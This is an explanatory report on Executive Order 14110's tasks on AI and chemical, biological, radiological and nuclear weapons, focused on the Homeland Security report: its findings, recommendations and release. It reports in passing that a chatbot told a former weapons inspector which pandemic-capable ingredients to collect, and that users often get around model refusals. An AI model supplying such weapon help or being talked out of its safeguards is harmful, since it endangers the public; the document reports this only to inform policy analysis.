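# Executive Order 14110 and the US Government's Reports on AI and Chemical, Biological and Nuclear Threats

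## What did Executive Order 14110 ask for on AI and weapons of mass destruction?

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, his main directive on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks for the first year alone, on subjects from housing discrimination to visas. A few of those tasks concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biden wanted agencies to work out whether AI could help people make or use such weapons and, if so, what the government should do about it. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his administration had delayed replacing key Biden-era directives.

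An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the agencies under the president's control. The Constitution does not mention such orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for the Congressional Research Service, explains that they carry legal force only when they rest on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke them. Biden's order therefore bound agencies only as long as no president revoked it. Section 13 also rules out any right that a private party could enforce, so no one outside the government could have used the order to force the Department of Homeland Security to write its report.

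The order spells out CBRN as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but doesn't define the four kinds of weapon. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons spread disease or toxins. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons produce one. The order's section on CBRN threats has "a particular focus on biological weapons", which makes sense if the worry is about AI in particular. A nuclear weapon needs scarce fissile material that governments guard. With biological weapons, a larger part of the obstacle is expertise, which a chatbot might supply.

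### Why officials worried in 2023

The clearest public statement of the fear came three months before the order, on July 25, 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified to a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Amodei said that some steps toward a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found in textbooks or through search engines and that normally takes specialized expertise. He said the models of the day could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that in two to three years, models without adequate safeguards would fill in all of them, which would greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large attack.

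Amodei supported that projection with growth rates. He said that each training run uses two to five times as many chips every year, that chips double in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms double in efficiency yearly. Together, these rates imply that the effective resources behind a model grow roughly six- to twentyfold a year. Predicting that this growth in resources will lead to competence at dangerous biology still requires a judgment about what models will be able to do with them. Outsiders could not check that judgment, because Amodei gave his findings only in outline and offered senators the details in private. He reported that all the US officials Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting".

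Senators from both parties were also alarmed, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small box of test tubes to White House officials as a demonstration. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had told him what to collect. But Casagrande was an expert, so what he could do with a chatbot's advice is weak evidence about what a novice could do.

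Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed attention to the problem but did not think the danger was established. In his annotations to the order (CNAS, 2023), he called the security risks in its definition of powerful models "somewhat speculative", though he said the best existing systems showed early signs of them. That seems a fair reading of the public evidence at the time, and it may also explain why Biden's first step on CBRN was largely to commission assessments.

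*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between the two kinds of AI at issue in the order. Chatbots might help a malicious user gather information and plan. Biological design tools, which are models that predict or design molecules such as proteins, might help someone create a more dangerous agent or evade a screening system. The two probably serve different users, since a design tool is of little use to someone who cannot interpret its output.

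### What "classified" and "Restricted Data" mean

Much of what agencies learned in carrying out the order never reached the public, partly for legal reasons. US law protects classified information from disclosure under a formal system with three levels. The federal regulations on nuclear secrecy, available in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), tie each level to the harm a leak could do. Top Secret is for exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Confidential for "undue risk to the common defense and security".

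Most information becomes classified because an official decides, under a standing executive order, that it needs protection, but information about nuclear weapons is classified by default. Congress created the category for it, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the category carried over the rigid controls of the wartime Manhattan Project. Restricted Data now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Anything new that fits this definition is classified until the Energy Department's director of classification decides otherwise. The department's authority over Restricted Data extends across the whole government, according to its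 *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), and the rules also apply to private people who generate such information.

If a tester asks a chatbot about the design of a nuclear weapon and it answers accurately, the tester may therefore have Restricted Data on the screen, even though no official has looked at it. An equally dangerous answer about a pathogen would be classified only if somebody with the authority to classify it did so. An assessment of nuclear risk would therefore probably be secret from the start, while an assessment of biological risk would be secret only as far as officials chose. An agency can also keep an unclassified document to itself, at least until somebody requests it under freedom of information law.

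### The duties in the order

The table lists the order's main duties that bear on CBRN weapons. The calendar dates come from counting forward from October 30, 2023.

| Section | Who leads | Task | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) | Commerce Secretary | Require companies to report on powerful models, including red-team results | 90 days (January 28, 2024) | The federal government |
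| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense Secretary | Hire the National Academies to study AI and biosecurity | 120 days for the contract (February 27, 2024); none for the study | The Defense Secretary and four other officials |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security Secretary | Evaluate how people could misuse AI for CBRN threats, and report | 180 days (April 27, 2024) | The president |
| 4.4(b)(i) | Director of the White House science office | Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days (April 27, 2024) | None named |
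| 4.1(b) | Energy Secretary | Plan and develop tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models | 270 days (July 26, 2024) | None named |
| 4.7(a) | Chief Data Officer Council | Write guidelines for security reviews of federal data | 270 days (July 26, 2024) | None named; agencies then carry out the reviews |
| 4.8 | National security adviser and a deputy chief of staff | Draft a national security memorandum on AI | 270 days (July 26, 2024) | The president |

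Section 4.4(a)(i) of the order told the Homeland Security Secretary to evaluate the potential for people to misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, and to consider how AI could help counter them. The Secretary had to consult the Energy Secretary, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, and, as appropriate, experts from AI laboratories, universities and independent testing groups. The Secretary then had to submit a report to the president that assessed which types of AI model might present CBRN risks to the United States and recommended ways to regulate or oversee their "training, deployment, publication, or use", including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails.

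This mandate is broad. It covers everything from training a model to what users do with it, and "publication" presumably includes releasing models for anyone to download. Biden asked for the report to describe "the progress of these efforts", which is closer to a first assessment than a verdict. The order didn't specify how to measure risk, and soon after the signing CSET asked what framework experts would use to compare biological risk with and without AI tools. The comparison matters because a chatbot that repeats what a library already offers adds little danger. According to CSET's summary of an event it held in June 2024, all three panelists wanted the required studies to test what people can do with AI against what they can do without it.

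Section 4.4(a)(ii) required the Defense Secretary to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the US government on science, for a study limited to biology. The study had to assess how AI can increase biosecurity risks, with attention to generative models trained on biological data, and how AI can reduce them. It also had to consider the national security implications of training models on data that the government owns or pays for, especially data on pathogens. The Defense Secretary could add other topics in synthetic biology. The 120-day limit applied only to signing the contract, so the Academies could take much longer than Homeland Security.

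Section 4.1(b) set out the Energy Department's main CBRN duty. It gave the Energy Secretary 270 days to develop a plan for AI testbeds (facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing) and model evaluation tools, and to carry out the plan as far as law and funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to detect whether a model could generate outputs that represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The list omits radiological threats, though "nuclear" may have been meant to cover them. The tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI can do, which fits Amodei's argument that policy should aim at the models of two or three years ahead. The Secretary also had to develop guardrails against the listed threats.

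In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), dated July 26, the White House listed this work as complete. Three months later, in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), it added that the department had used its tools to test AI models for risks to nuclear security. Neither announcement included results.

Most of the order addressed agencies, but section 4.2 required reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted that presidents have routinely used this law to oversee US companies. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), is useful in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily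 be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its first example of such a task is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards.

The order based its reporting requirements on computing power until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about twelve days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. The lower threshold covered biological design tools that might not otherwise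 have counted, because a specialized model with fewer parameters does not obviously fit a definition based on broad training data and many uses.

Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm so that its developers can fix the weakness. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance, this included any tests a company had run on whether its model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. This interim wording left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it covered only tests that a company "has conducted", without requiring any. The order did not require models to pass any tests, though Amodei had asked for tests that models must pass before release. The White House said that by October 2024 companies had notified the Commerce Department of red-team results.

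Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious buyer could order something dangerous. Screening customers and sequences had been voluntary. Section 4.4(b) required OSTP to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund life-science research then had to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that follow it. CSET welcomed the step but pointed out that it does not cover a lone attacker without a federal grant.

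Section 4.7 required agencies to review their own data for information that could aid the development of CBRN weapons, including by being used to train an AI system. Agencies had to do this because a dataset that is harmless alone can be risky in combination with others. Section 4.8, which does not mention CBRN weapons, called for a memorandum to govern military and intelligence uses of AI and to address adversaries' uses of it.

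### What section 4.4 leaves out

Section 4.4 of the order required a report on AI and CBRN threats from Homeland Security but not from the Energy Department, though people often describe the order as having commissioned one from each. The section mentions the Energy Secretary only as someone for others to consult, and lists the department's experts among those Homeland Security should ask. The Energy Department did later work on a separate classified report about AI and nuclear threats, as FedScoop reported in 2024.

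The mistake is understandable. In its progress report of April 29, 2024, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions*, the White House credited Homeland Security, Energy and OSTP together with "in-depth study" of how people might misuse AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. The same sentence mentions only one report, from Homeland Security. Coverage on the day of signing may have added to the confusion. Roll Call correctly wrote that the Energy and Homeland Security departments would assess AI threats, but these were threats to power, water and pipeline companies, covered in a different section of the order.

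The order also does not specify whether the Homeland Security report should be published. Other sections explicitly require publication. The Treasury had to issue a "public report" on cybersecurity in banking, the Energy Department had to issue one on the electric grid, and a council of science advisers had to make its paper on AI in research publicly available. Section 4.4 has no such requirement, but this probably doesn't mean Biden wanted the CBRN report kept secret. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department to report to the president on AI models that anyone can download, also with no instruction to publish, and the department released that report. Section 4.4 does not require Homeland Security to classify its findings either. Officials decided whether to publish after the report was finished. It reached the White House in April 2024 and the public in June, according to Axios' *DHS*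 (2024).

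## What does the Homeland Security report say?

The report that the Department of Homeland Security sent to President Biden in April 2024 is 24 pages long, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This account is based on news stories by reporters who read it and on interviews with Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed the office that wrote it. That office, Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD), expected AI to make it easier to plan and carry out chemical and biological attacks. But Callahan said AI had not yet made such weapons easier to create. Most of the office's recommendations were for standards and guidance that it wanted in place before AI did so.

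The CWMD office works on preventing and detecting attacks, while the FBI, the Energy Department and other agencies would take over after one. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024) told a House subcommittee in March that the office had lost 24 federal employees, about a tenth of its workforce, in the five months to February, when it was at risk of closure. Her staff were working on the AI report during that time, and she later said that the report demonstrated the office's value. The office therefore had some reason to exaggerate the danger, but Callahan told interviewers that working on the report had left her less worried about AI.

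Callahan said on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that her team talked to every major developer of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), as well as international allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. She said it then took its findings to other federal agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly". MeriTalk also lists the Energy Department and third-party model evaluators, so the office seems to have consulted every group that Biden had named. After the signing, CSET had asked whether life scientists who do not specialize in weapons would be involved. The published lists include academics but do not give their fields. Some of Callahan's staff tried using AI on the report, but she said that none of the output went into it.

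### Why chemistry and biology

Biden had asked about all four kinds of CBRN threat, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. In FedScoop's *DHS official*, a May 2024 interview, Callahan said that AI was further along in those fields and that the information was easier to get. Developers could collect chemical equations and "bio-recipes" from the open internet for training, but research on radiological and nuclear weapons is often on closed networks and may be classified. The Energy Department was also writing its own classified report, so Callahan's office left the nuclear questions to it.

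In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, a reporter asked Callahan whether the focus on chemical and biological weapons reflected what the country would face soonest. She replied that any weapon of mass destruction is a low-probability, high-impact threat, and that AI's use in chemistry and biology was simply more mature. The focus therefore does not mean that the office considered these weapons the worst threat.

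It is less clear who was looking at radiological weapons. Callahan said the Energy Department's report would cover both radiological and nuclear threats, but the department's spokesperson mentioned only nuclear ones. The spokesperson may just have been imprecise.

### What the office found

The report's main finding is that AI lowers barriers to entry. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) says that publicly available tools could help a malicious person learn what a chemical or biological weapon consists of and how to develop and deliver it. Axios reported a related concern that AI makes experiments to design new molecules easier, both for drug developers and for people who want to poison others.

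The office worded its warning cautiously. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes a passage in which wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". Nextgov quotes another, in which the tools may change the threat landscape "over time". Riotta (2024) was blunter in *US DHS Warns of AI-Fueled Chemical and Biological Threats*, writing that AI is lowering the barriers to creating and deploying new chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Callahan said that July that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". The two claims are compatible if the office meant that AI was starting to help with ideas and research, but that this help had not yet led to a finished weapon.

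That reading fits the comparison Callahan gave FedScoop. She said people likened using ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and some expected later models to be more like a graduate student. The comparison is loose, because an undergraduate could greatly help someone with no biology training but would add almost nothing for a trained microbiologist. Callahan was also describing the chatbots of spring 2024, and she expected them to improve.

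Callahan was more confident that making a weapon would remain difficult, telling GZERO Media that "the physical creation of these threats remains hard" and that there are many steps between an idea and its execution. The office used the term "digital-to-physical frontier" for the boundary between designing something on a screen and making it. In May 2024, Callahan said the risk of someone crossing it with AI's help was perhaps three to five years away, or between 2027 and 2029. Georgia Tech's *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America’s Worst Day*, an account of talks she gave in September 2024, likewise describes AI as not yet advanced enough to help the average person build such weapons.

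The office identified one way around this obstacle: "cloud labs," which customers use remotely by sending instructions for people or machines to carry out. Nextgov reported the office's concern that someone could use such a lab to develop components of a weapon without having their own laboratory, and possibly without revealing who they are. If so, a shortage of equipment and laboratory skills protects the public less than it seems to. How much less depends on whether the operators check their customers and orders, and the accounts of the report give no figures on that.

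The office also warned that "known limitations" in US chemical and biological security regulations, and in their enforcement, could combine with AI to make dangerous research outcomes more likely. The warning covered accidents as well as attacks, since a well-meaning scientist could use AI to design something harmful without realizing it. Riotta writes that existing regulations and export controls do not account for harmful genetic sequences created with AI's help. This is presumably because controls tend to rely on lists of known dangers, which may not include a new sequence. The office also acknowledged that the federal government had no overarching legal framework for AI, and that responsibility for it was spread across many agencies.

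AI developers were testing their models in different ways. In 2023 the leading companies had voluntarily promised Biden that they would work on safety and security, including high-risk threats such as CBRN weapons. Callahan found that they took the promise seriously but weren't sure how to keep it. Some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their usual security staff, and some asked the government to examine their models. A clean test result at one company therefore might not mean the same as one at another. The office also reported that developers had "inconsistent access" to experts on these weapons, which a company can't easily fix alone if much of the expertise is inside government.

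The report also noted, according to Axios, that some current chemical and biological AI models had high failure rates, confabulated (gave plausible but false output) and used data of uncertain quality. These flaws frustrate legitimate researchers, but they also make the models less useful to an attacker, who may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The office expected the models to become more accurate with further development. AI experts were less sure, Axios reported, because some kinds of error could be hard to correct and might even result from how the models fundamentally work.

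Biden had also asked how AI could help counter CBRN threats, and the office was fairly enthusiastic. It saw uses in disease surveillance and diagnostics, and in spotting patterns that might reveal an attack in preparation. It also called for tools that could trace a chemical or biological agent to its source or check whether countries are complying with weapons agreements. Callahan testified in March that the office had already begun to use AI in cargo screening, disease monitoring and detection technology. She told the podcast that it was using AI in radiological and nuclear detection, but did not want to say much more.

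### What it recommended

The office's recommendation with the most direct effect on science is to set criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of the public databases that AI developers use, or for protecting the data in some other way. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the office's example, sequence information associated with toxicity or the ability to cause disease. Officials and scientists would first have to agree on which data are too dangerous to leave public. Database owners would then remove those data or restrict access to them, so developers who train on public material would no longer collect them.

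Leaving data out may work better than training a model to refuse dangerous questions, because users often find ways around refusals. But a model might still work out some of the missing information from what remains. Callahan also conceded that a lot of information is already online and would be "very hard to protect" from AI. Researchers trying to treat a disease may need the same data, so the criteria for excluding it would have to be narrow. The office's term, "tactical exclusion", suggests that it intended them to be.

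The office proposed customer checks for data that were not yet freely available. Callahan compared these to the "know-your-customer" procedures that banks use to identify their clients. Many of the most valuable biology and chemistry databases require subscriptions, and their owners could ask for credentials as well as payment. When FedScoop asked whether academic organizations were open to the idea, Callahan would not discuss particular databases but said that people had been very supportive of appropriate controls on sensitive data.

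The office wanted similar checks on certain tools and services, including, according to MeriTalk, biological design tools and chemical retrosynthesis tools, which suggest how to make a given molecule. The office also recommended more oversight of access to remotely controlled laboratories and suggested that biological labs consider appointing an official to guard the digital-to-physical frontier. These measures seem well matched to Callahan's view of the threat. If making the weapon is the hardest step, it makes sense to watch the places where an attacker would seek help with it.

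The office called for "granular release practices" for source code and model weights (a model's parameters). Neither Nextgov nor FedScoop explains the phrase, but it probably means that a developer could share some parts with everyone and others only with approved users, instead of publishing everything or nothing. Riotta instead describes the recommendation as encouraging developers to release their code and weights voluntarily. The first reading fits the quoted phrase better. It also fits better with another recommendation, quoted by MeriTalk, for guardrails against the theft or leakage of sensitive weights, because it would be odd to ask companies both to protect their weights and to give them away.

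Callahan had little to say about models that anyone can download. She told FedScoop that they had "pros and cons", and told GZERO Media that they were not the report's focus and that she cared more about what data went into a model. This seems to dismiss the issue too quickly, because a company can monitor and cut off users of a model it runs on its own servers, but not users who have their own copies. Axios reported, however, that the office argued that open models would make it easier for bad actors to engineer pathogens, a view that many national security officials shared.

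The office also wanted government standards for evaluating large language models, with test questions or lines of questioning and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop thought it was unclear what this would involve, and many details do seem to be missing. Callahan explained in a podcast interview that government experts would write benchmarks for developers to use in their own red-teaming, and that the government would not test private models itself. She expected the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute to turn the experts' knowledge into unclassified guidance that did not itself serve as a recipe.

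Writing such guidance would be difficult, because a precise description of a forbidden answer reveals part of it. A vague description would leave each developer to set its own threshold, which was the problem the office wanted to solve. The accounts also do not specify what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The stated purpose was "to improve the models", so the office probably expected developers to fix the fault and test again. That is weaker than the compulsory pre-release tests Amodei had proposed.

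The report also proposes a standard framework under which third parties would evaluate and red-team models before release, and developers would report hazards discovered afterward. FedScoop describes the framework as building on the voluntary commitments.

To encourage people to report problems, the office recommended a "safe harbor", meaning protection from punishment for those who come forward. Callahan told GZERO Media that the government might refrain from civil or criminal prosecution when a laboratory worker or salesperson reports something suspicious, or when a researcher reports having inadvertently created a new threat. The protection is more valuable in the researcher's case, because a scientist who fears prosecution has a strong reason to keep quiet about an accident. Callahan said that this protection "may need regulation", one of her few acknowledgments that voluntary action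 might not be enough.

The people who test models may not recognize a dangerous answer. The office therefore suggested that the government train evaluators and red teams in CBRN threats, including specific high-risk materials and ways of spreading them. The training would be limited to people who had passed a background check or obtained a security clearance. Companies without cleared staff would have to hire some or send their models to cleared outside testers.

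The office also wanted agencies to agree on "classification parameters" for information on AI and CBRN threats. The law already largely settles what is classified about nuclear weapons, but officials have to decide what to classify in chemistry and biology, so one agency could publish a test result that another would keep secret. With common guidance, a company would also know in advance which of its findings the government might consider secret.

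Many of the remaining proposals were for coordination inside government. The office wanted to add AI to the plan for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy and to several presidential memoranda on national security. It also wanted agencies to include AI in the threat information they regularly share with state, local, tribal and territorial officials, and it proposed programs to educate policymakers, scientists and the public. According to FedScoop, many of the proposals were about building consensus among security and health officials. Such proposals may be useful, but it is hard to tell from them what anyone should do differently.

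### Did the report give Biden what he asked for?

The White House had asked for recommendations on every stage of a model's life, from training to use. The office covered each stage, proposing data restrictions for training, outside testing before deployment, graded release for publication and customer checks for use. As the order required, it also discussed different types of model, including large language models, biological design tools and foundation models built for chemistry or biology. The press accounts mention no ranking of these types by danger, though a ranking would have helped a president decide what to regulate first.

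Biden also wanted the recommendations to include "requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails", but the office offered less. Nextgov notes that its findings are not enforceable mandates, and Callahan told GZERO Media that the office was not asking for any new authorities or regulations "in the first instance", though officials might revisit the question if gaps emerged. The order's wording allowed for oversight as an alternative to regulation, so the office arguably did what Biden asked. Still, it had already identified gaps in chemical and biological rules, so it seems strange to wait for gaps to emerge before proposing new law.

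Callahan gave two reasons for this approach. The first was that regulation is reactive and would probably address "yesterday's problem", a view she attributed to Biden and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. The second was that existing laws could already do a lot, including those on export controls, intellectual property, privacy, cybersecurity, crime and the government's power to review foreign investments. Different agencies enforce these laws, which she considered both a weakness, because nobody is in charge, and a strength, because the government can approach a problem from several directions.

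Some of these tools seem better suited to the job than others. Export controls already exist to keep dangerous technology from foreign buyers. Copyright seems a poor defense against terrorism, though Callahan suggested to FedScoop that the government could use it against someone who drew on copyrighted material to create a threat. She also told GZERO Media that it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force. These federal security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals were no longer in effect, and only Congress could fill the gap.

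Callahan's experience with online advertising also raises doubts about relying on voluntary commitments. In the early 2000s she worked with companies that had promised to regulate themselves on targeted ads. She told the podcast that they meant well, but the standards were loose and there was no real enforcement. Each company applied the rules in its own way, which led to a "race to the bottom". She concluded that AI developers needed clear and consistent guidance early on. Such guidance would address the loose standards but not the lack of enforcement. When the host pointed out that nobody was really judging the AI companies' promises, Callahan said that breaking them could have legal consequences, though she noted that she was not speaking as a lawyer. She later suggested that civil penalties were possible.

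### Evidence and doubts

None of the accounts gives a measured figure for uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other resources alone. Nor do they describe an experiment comparing people with and without AI, which CSET and others had called for. It seems unlikely that the report contains such an experiment and every reporter left it out, since the document is short and they quoted its findings at length.

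The timing also suggests that the main conclusion came from expert judgment. Callahan's testimony of March 20, more than a month before the office finished the report, already stated that AI would likely lower the barrier for all actors to "conceptualize and conduct" CBRN attacks. Homeland Security used the same phrase in the excerpts it released in April. Callahan also said the office had found that AI had not yet made such weapons easier to create, but she did not explain how it reached that finding. So the public has little basis for checking either claim, beyond the number and variety of people the office consulted.

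Some former officials commented on the excerpts at the time. Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, quotes Javed Ali, a former senior counterterrorism coordinator on the National Security Council. Ali said it was unclear how far states or groups would use AI, because producing a working weapon involves various technical and logistical hurdles. He expected AI to help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture and deployment, especially for nuclear weapons. John Cohen, a former acting head of intelligence at Homeland Security, sounded more worried. He told Barr that terrorists could use AI to obtain instructions for weapons of mass destruction, choose targets and find more disruptive methods of delivery.

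Callahan accepted most of what Ali said. She called the report "clear eyed and not alarmist" and complained about the "fairly breathless language" in other reports' headings. She answered doubters mainly by saying that the office wanted standards in place now rather than in five years, when the risk might be greater. She also described "pathway defeat", which means giving the authorities several chances to stop an attacker between the first idea and the finished weapon. On this view, it matters little that AI helps mainly with the early steps, because the authorities can intervene there too.

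This is a reasonable answer for the recommendations on test questions, training for evaluators and common rules on classification, which would waste fairly little money if the threat turned out to be small. But restricting scientific data would burden legitimate researchers from the start, and without a measurement of uplift the office could not show how much the restrictions improved safety.

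## What was published in 2024, and what was held back?

For about eight weeks in the spring of 2024, the public could read only a short summary of the Homeland Security report. The full text came out in June, and there is no sign of a longer or classified version. The Energy Department's nuclear report stayed secret. People can easily mistake another Energy Department document, released the same day as the fact sheet, for a public summary of the nuclear report.

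### From April to June

The order gave Homeland Security until Saturday, April 27, 2024. MeriTalk reported that the CWMD office completed the report in late April, and it reached Biden at about the same time, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. On Monday, April 29, the department issued the fact sheet and a press release. According to MeriTalk, the White House announced that day that agencies had finished all their 180-day tasks. It evidently considered the report task complete once the president had received the report.

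The department caused some confusion about what it was publishing. In the headline of its press release, DHS (2024) accurately announced that it "Releases" guidelines on AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and "Submits" the CBRN report. But in the opening paragraph it listed the CBRN report among the resources it was "unveiling", and near the end it invited people to read the report but linked to the fact sheet instead.

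News accounts differed on how much of the report the department had released. MeriTalk wrote that the department had issued "select portions" of a report to the president. Barr mentioned "selected excerpts" but also wrote that the department had released the report that Monday. Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) called it "a new report". It also named the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of Homeland Security, as a joint author, though the press release credits only the CWMD office with the CBRN analysis. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives April 29 as the date of the report itself. Anyone who cites "the report" from these April accounts is probably citing the fact sheet.

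In May, Callahan told FedScoop that the president's advisers had recommended making the report public. She described it as "before the president right now", which suggests that the White House, not her office, would decide whether to publish it. FedScoop later wrote that publication followed "apparent suggestions" from presidential advisers. Neither article names the advisers or explains why publication took until June. The president's staff may have needed time to read the report, or officials may have been checking it for sensitive material.

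Accounts differ on the day the full report was released. MeriTalk gives Friday, June 21. Bloomberg Government and Riotta give Monday, June 24, but a Nextgov article from the same month placed the release "last week", which fits Friday better. Bloomberg Government also wrote that its reporters saw the report first. Its story is timed at 5 a.m. in Washington, so they must have had the text before the working day began. Perhaps the department posted the file on Friday and announced it on Monday. The full report followed the fact sheet by either 53 or 56 days.

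None of the accounts mentions changes to the text during those weeks, but they disagree about whether it was finished in April. Riotta wrote that the department had teased "a draft" that month, while MeriTalk and FedScoop reported that the office had finished the report by then. The quotations support MeriTalk and FedScoop, because the long passage about "intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes" that Barr quoted in April matches what Nextgov quoted from the full report in June. Other parts of the text could still have changed.

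Axios calls the report the AI and CBRN "Report to the President", while Georgia Tech gives a longer title that begins "Reducing the Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence" and lists the four kinds of threat. These are almost certainly the same document, since Axios says the findings released in June came from the report that the White House received in April.

### What the full report added

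The excerpts published in April included the report's main warning, that AI may help more people plan and carry out CBRN attacks. They also covered gaps in US chemical and biological security rules and differences in how AI companies tested their models. MeriTalk quoted a call for "adaptive and iterative" governance of AI, and Barr reported a call for the United States to work with international partners. Several passages that reporters quoted in June had therefore been public for two months.

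The recommendations were much harder to find. DHS promised "recommended steps" in its press release but did not list them. Nextgov reported in April that they covered oversight of the training, deployment, publication and use of AI models. Biden had used almost the same words in the order, so readers learned little beyond what he had asked for. The April coverage does not mention the proposals to keep sensitive data out of training sets, protect people who report problems or set thresholds for dangerous answers. Some of the missing detail came out in May, when Callahan described customer checks for scientific databases in her interview with FedScoop.

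The full report described the office's ideas more concretely. To keep outsiders from stealing or copying a model's weights, for example, the office suggested cybersecurity training and programs against insider threats, MeriTalk reported. For access to high-risk scientific tools, it pointed to CISA's "Secure by Design" initiative, which encourages companies to build security into products from the start. It also named Homeland Security's new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board as one way to share information. Barr had reported in April that the board had 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

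The full report also included more about AI's weaknesses and benefits. Axios reported that it described high failure rates in some chemical and biological models, as well as AI's contribution to better crop yields. The April coverage mentions neither. The fact sheet did cover some benefits, but most headlines about it focused on weapons. Readers who saw only those headlines would probably have been more alarmed than those who read all 24 pages of the report.

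The eight-week delay mattered most to people the office had not consulted. Many of its recommendations depended on AI developers, laboratories and owners of scientific databases, and those it had not consulted could not act on proposals they had not seen. However, eight weeks is a short time for a government, and the recommendations were not binding.

### Was there a classified version?

No official or document in the public accounts mentions a classified annex to the Homeland Security report, or any version fuller than the one released in June. This doesn't prove that none exists, but Callahan had several natural occasions to mention one. In interviews with FedScoop, the Washington AI Network and GZERO Media, she brought up the Energy Department's classified report to explain why her own office had concentrated on chemistry and biology, but she did not mention a classified companion to her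 own report. The published notes to another interview, *DHS Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan on AI Threats* (Frazier, Callahan and Patja, 2024), link to the public report and mention no other version.

Callahan held some things back, telling GZERO Media that she didn't want to "give away too many secrets" about where the threats were. Such caution is to be expected from the head of an office that works on detecting weapons, and it does not suggest that her staff had written a second report.

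In October 2024, the White House (2024) published the national security memorandum on AI that the order had called for, and disclosed in the public text that a classified annex covers further matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An agency can also keep a document's existence secret, so this disclosure doesn't settle whether the Homeland Security report has an annex too. But without any evidence of one, it seems reasonable to treat the public report as the whole report.

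If so, this report had a public summary and an unpublished fuller version for only about eight weeks. The lasting division is between a public report, mainly on chemical and biological threats, and a secret one on nuclear threats.

The office must also have unpublished working material, such as notes from its conversations with AI companies. A department spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would integrate AI into its "established threat and risk assessments" and its planning and purchasing for federal and local partners. The office could therefore later update its view of the danger in internal documents without sending the president another report.

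### The Energy Department's "summary report"

On April 29, the Energy Department also released a "summary report" on the use of AI in critical energy infrastructure, such as the electric grid (DOE, 2024). The department's cybersecurity and emergency response office, CESER, led the work, with help from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The report could easily be mistaken for a public summary of the classified nuclear report, but that report was still unfinished. In May, a department spokesperson told FedScoop that the effort to produce it was "ongoing".

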